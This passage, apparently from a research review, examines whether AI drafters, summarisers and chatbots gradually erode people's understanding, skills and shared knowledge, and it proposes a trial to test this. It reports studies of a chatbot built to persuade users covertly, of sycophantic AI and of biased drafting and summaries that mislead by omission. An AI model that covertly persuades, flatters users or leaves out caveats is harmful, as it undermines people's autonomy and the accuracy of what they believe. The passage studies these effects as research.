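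Lazar and Cuéllar think people must do some things themselves, though they accept that democracies already delegate a great deal to parties, lawyers and elected representatives. Citizens who meet may come to take each other's interests into account, and an agent can't go through that change for them. AI can help them find common ground, as mediators like the Habermas Machine try to do, but collective decisions also need procedures simple enough for the losers to see how they lost. An agent that speaks for an excluded minority gives its members only an "ersatz substitute" for taking part.

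This argument is much stronger for deciding a town's future than for reporting a missed bin collection. It also depends on what would happen without the agent. If the cleaners would otherwise say nothing, an AI-written letter in good English is a gain. But it is a poor substitute for a meeting with an interpreter, held when the cleaners can come, if the council uses the letter as a reason not to hold one.

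### How to tell whether officials understand the public better

A council could phone a random sample of respondents and ask what their main point was, how much it mattered to them and what compromise they would accept. Some officials would then read the full responses, while others would spend the same time with an AI summary. Both groups would predict the phone answers. If the officials with the summary predicted better, AI would have improved their understanding, even if the summary left out some details.

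Averages could still hide the loss of a rare argument. To check for this, a few experts could read a sample in full, list every fact that should change the plan, and count how many of those facts reached the person making the decision.

The best measure of AI's effect on complaints is how many justified ones succeed and who makes them. If more people with poor English won their cases and nobody waited much longer, AI would have widened access. If complaints doubled while the number upheld stayed the same, most of the extra work would probably have been wasted, unless overworked staff were rejecting good cases.

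The easiest check is to phone fifty people who wrote to object to losing the evening bus, read each person the themes the AI found in their letter, and ask what it missed.

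## Do the effects build up, and can they be reversed?

A council can phone fifty residents to find out whether this month's AI summaries of their letters were any good. The calls won't show whether officials will understand residents less well next year, or whether they could easily go back to reading the letters. The gradual view depends on both, because a small effect becomes a large loss only if it grows with use or reinforces itself, and if people can't easily undo it.

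Studies lasting several weeks have found little build-up of effects on political opinions, but some change in whom people prefer to confide in. Mathematical models show how one loss could lead to further losses, though they depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Researchers have reversed some effects of AI fairly easily, but only after brief use.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best test of whether AI's influence on opinions builds up is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that secretly argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when a related topic came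 up, such as jobs or money. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the hidden persuasion had a small effect that was probably real, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

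The effect didn't clearly grow over time. In seven weekly surveys, the people with the persuasive chatbot never differed significantly from the rest. Some participants had talked more about money and work before the experiment, which gave the chatbot more openings. They had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. Even they had only about two such conversations each, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of having fifty.

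The hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. Four in ten people never encountered it, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities for it. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing also made the open conversation look stronger, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, but some of the hidden remarks were weeks old when they measured theirs. The hidden persuasion had about three times its average effect among people who had talked about a suitable topic in the previous 24 hours. This suggests the effect fades within days, but these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

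Some effects of AI conversations do last. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers told people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Three weeks later, more than half the shift in opinion remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. An effect can therefore last for weeks even if further exposure doesn't increase it.

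### Why drafting and summarising could be different

When the engineer asks an AI drafter for an email about the launch, every sentence it offers is about the launch, so a biased drafter can influence her view of it without first changing the subject. She then sends the email as her own view. In the autocomplete experiments, one session with a biased assistant moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as far as the open conversation about basic income moved people. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but it suggests that a biased drafter may have more influence than a chatbot's passing remarks.

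A summariser can mislead by leaving things out, and an omission is harder to notice than an argument. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment rated the persuasive chatbot slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The manager can't react this way to a caveat that the summary left out, because he has never seen it.

But the persuasive chatbot pushed each person in the same direction for eight weeks. Ordinary AI drafting tools aren't designed to do that, and may make the engineer sound too certain in one message and too cautious in another. Even a consistent distortion might not build up, because her manager could learn to allow for it.

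### Habits, language and skills

There are more signs of lasting change in whom people turn to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Most discussed personal problems every other day with an AI that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

By the end of the study, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The shift in advice-seeking came early and then held steady, but they felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though it remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

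Shi, Fang and colleagues report a 28-day study of 981 people in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Short daily conversations with AI made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans, but only if the conversations had been personal. In the researchers' shorter experiments, even people who had asked for a human listener but got an AI were more willing to choose AI next time.

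This habit could grow over time, since each conversation makes the next one more likely. But these people were asking AI for support, not using it to communicate with someone. A manager might similarly get used to asking his AI assistant what the engineer meant instead of asking her, but neither study tested that.

The evidence on language is weaker. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most of the words AI overuses had become somewhat more common in unscripted spoken English since 2022. People may be copying AI, or AI may have picked up words that were already spreading. To find out which, researchers would have to track people's speech and their use of AI over a long period.

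The best-known evidence of lost skills comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors who began using AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. However, the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients seen before and after differed, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

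In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), clinicians who use AI to plan cancer treatment describe gradually becoming less sharp at planning by hand. Asking a colleague the right question is also a skill, but these studies don't show whether people lose it when AI handles their messages. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in worrying conversations with Claude, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a change in who left feedback could explain it.

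### How shared knowledge could collapse

Small effects could still add up to a large loss if each one made the next one bigger. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models one way this could happen. In the model, people need general knowledge, such as how suppliers usually behave, and knowledge of their own situation, such as whether a particular supplier will be late. Someone who works through a problem gets an answer and also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An AI can give them the answer without adding to that knowledge.

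In slightly simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes like this:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + Σ²

Here X is the stock, E is people's total effort, λ is how much each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast old knowledge goes out of date. If Σ² is 0.1 and nobody makes any effort, a stock of 5 falls to 3.3 after one period and to 2.5 after two.

People make less effort when they gain less from it. An accurate AI reduces the gain, and so does a shortage of general knowledge, because someone who doesn't understand suppliers can do little with a fact about one of them. The results of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model depend heavily on how strongly people react to a smaller gain, expressed as an elasticity, ε. When ε is 4, a 10% fall in the gain reduces effort by about a third.

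If a small stock of knowledge is just holding steady and half of it disappears, keeping the remaining half steady takes about a quarter of the earlier effort.

| Elasticity (ε) | Effort people now make, compared with before | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One half | It recovers |
| 4 | One quarter | Borderline |
| 6 | One eighth | It keeps shrinking |

Below an elasticity of 4, knowledge always recovers to some positive level, though a more accurate AI makes that level lower. Above 4, knowledge can fall past a tipping point, after which it keeps shrinking even if people stop using AI altogether. This is the kind of irreversible loss that people who hold the gradual view fear.

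*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured this elasticity. It probably differs between fields. Doctors, for example, have to complete years of training however good their software is. People may also add to general knowledge by putting the effort they save into other problems.

Changing other assumptions weakens the result too:

- **AI adds general knowledge itself.** This is most plausible where a computer can check the result, as with mathematical proofs. The stock then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it.
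- **A little effort adds a lot to shared knowledge.** If what each person contributes grows only with the square root of their effort, the threshold rises from 4 to 8.
- **People share what they learn more widely.** This raises the stock and makes collapse less likely. If AI improves sharing fast enough, knowledge need not disappear even when AI becomes extremely accurate.
- **Generations overlap.** Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical groups that replace one another all at once. In a real office, an engineer near retirement can still teach a new one.

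Some evidence fits the model. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may only have moved their reasoning into private chats, where researchers can't see it.

The same could happen to an office's shared knowledge. When the engineer and her manager talk through a late delivery, both learn something about suppliers. If his assistant gives him a new date instead, he gets what he needs, but neither of them learns much. In terms of the model, a company could offset this by having its agents record their reasons where the whole team reads them.

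### How a false belief could lock in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a different loop, in which an AI learns what people believe and repeats it to them. People become more confident in their beliefs because the AI seems to agree, and the AI then learns and repeats these more confident beliefs.

In the model, everyone keeps collecting evidence of their own about some unknown quantity. Their confidence changes by the rule:

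qₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + Wqₜ

Here q is each participant's total confidence, p is the confidence that comes from their own evidence, and W is a table of how much each participant trusts each of the others. With one AI and N − 1 people who don't talk to each other, a false belief locks in if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. In a team of ten people, if both are 0.3, the result is 0.9. Each time a belief goes from the people to the AI and back, the confidence it brings shrinks by a tenth, and the team ends up with the right answer. If both are 0.4, the result is 1.6, so five round trips multiply the confidence by about ten. New evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so it can't keep up, and early mistakes become permanent.

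This happens because people count the same evidence twice. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent, although it already includes what they told it. Suppose a manager's digest lists three colleagues who expect a March launch, and all three got that idea from yesterday's digest. He would count one opinion as three, but if the digest showed where each opinion came from, he could count the evidence once and the loop would have little effect. People in the model also can't talk to each other, whereas in an office a phone call might reveal that nobody had checked with the supplier.

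Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loop in about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models. When an updated model replaced an older one, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages tended to start shrinking faster, or growing more slowly. Over the full year, though, the range narrowed among users of GPT-4 and widened among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the drops and call for randomised trials with people.

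How quickly an AI learns from its users may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents another theoretical model, in which an AI can reliably improve what people learn only if it updates slowly enough. Separate AIs trained on local or specialised information also do better in the model than a single AI for everybody, which is an argument against giving every team in an office the same summariser.

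Even when everyone uses the same model, how similar their writing becomes can depend on the instructions they give it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analysed 6,875 essays and found that vague requests to improve an essay made the depth of argument more similar across essays, while more structured instructions to the same AI made it more varied.

### What people have been able to undo

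False beliefs can be easy to correct once somebody identifies them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. The researchers knew which beliefs to correct, but when a summary leaves out a caveat, the reader's misunderstanding may go unnoticed.

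AI's effect on a person's writing can also disappear quickly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and some were allowed to use AI. A week later, they all wrote another essay on the topic without AI. The signs of AI writing had disappeared from the second essays, but students who had been allowed AI the first time still did slightly better than the others.

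The benefit faded for students who had AI write their first essay, but this group probably had fewer than ten people. The experiment shows that using AI doesn't immediately change how people write, but it doesn't show that someone could easily stop after using it for three years.

Institutions can adapt too. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to track records when cover letters stopped being informative, and some public bodies now limit the length of complaints. Institutions can also change how people use AI by changing what they reward. In one of two studies in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a different reward made AI-assisted stories more varied on six of seven measures. A company that praised staff for spotting problems rather than for answering quickly might get more questions and fewer polished replies.

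However, users may not push AI companies to change. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 55% chose to continue with the one that agreed with them, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

Lost skills are probably harder to restore than beliefs. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, argues that the remedy is simple in principle, because people can start practising again. But this works only if they once had the skill and their employer gives them time to practise. A new engineer who has always let a delegate deal with suppliers has no earlier skill to recover.

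*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which dependence on AI becomes irreversible, and reports that the model fits evidence of lost skills in four fields, including the colonoscopy study. But for each field, the researchers chose the rate of forgetting that would reproduce the decline, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the model. Evidence that people got worse also can't show that they would never recover. To find out whether they would, researchers would have to take the AI away and keep measuring people's skills.

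### A trial that could decide the matter

The missing experiment would follow real teams for months and test how well their members know each other's views. It would randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, because one person's AI drafter affects everyone who reads her emails. Some teams would use no AI intermediaries, some only drafters, some only summarisers, and some drafters, summarisers and delegates together. After six months, every team would work without AI intermediaries for two more months.

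Each month, the members would privately answer questions about their current work, such as how likely a March launch is from 0 to 100, what could delay it, and how much they would mind a delay. They would then guess each colleague's answers. If the engineer puts the likelihood at 60 and her manager guesses 85, his error is 25 points. The engineer would also say whether she thinks he knows about the supplier, because two people can both know something without being able to act on it together.

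AI could make these guesses more accurate just by making everyone think alike. To allow for this, the researchers would compare each person's guesses with those of an imaginary stranger who knows only the team's average answer:

score = 1 − (person's average error ÷ stranger's average error)

If the manager is wrong by 12 points on average and the stranger by 20, the manager's score is 0.4. If the team's opinions become so similar that he and the stranger are both wrong by only 6 points, his score is zero, because he no longer knows anything about his colleagues that he couldn't learn from the average.

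Suppose that teams without AI score 0.40 throughout. The teams with AI could show any of these patterns:

| What AI does to understanding | Month 1 | Month 6 | After two months without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves it | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Harms it slightly, without build-up | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Harms it more and more, but reversibly | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Harms it more and more, and the harm lasts | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

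Only the last pattern would support the concern, raised under the gradual view, that the loss would be hard to undo. If team scores typically vary by about 0.15 around their average, a trial with 36 teams in each of four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups. A large company could manage the 144 teams if it introduced its AI tools to different teams at different times.

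*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is a precedent for parts of this design. Its participants spent three weeks either talking to a chatbot or playing word games, and the researchers checked on them again four weeks later. The office trial could similarly train the teams without AI in ordinary email tools, so that they also got something new. Its researchers would count phone calls, meetings and questions about what a message meant, to see whether people returned to them after the AI was removed.

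About half the teams should be new. Colleagues who have worked together for years can rely on what they learned about each other before AI arrived, and six months may be too short for that knowledge to fade. People who have only met through AI intermediaries lack that earlier knowledge, so their guesses about each other should show any harm sooner.
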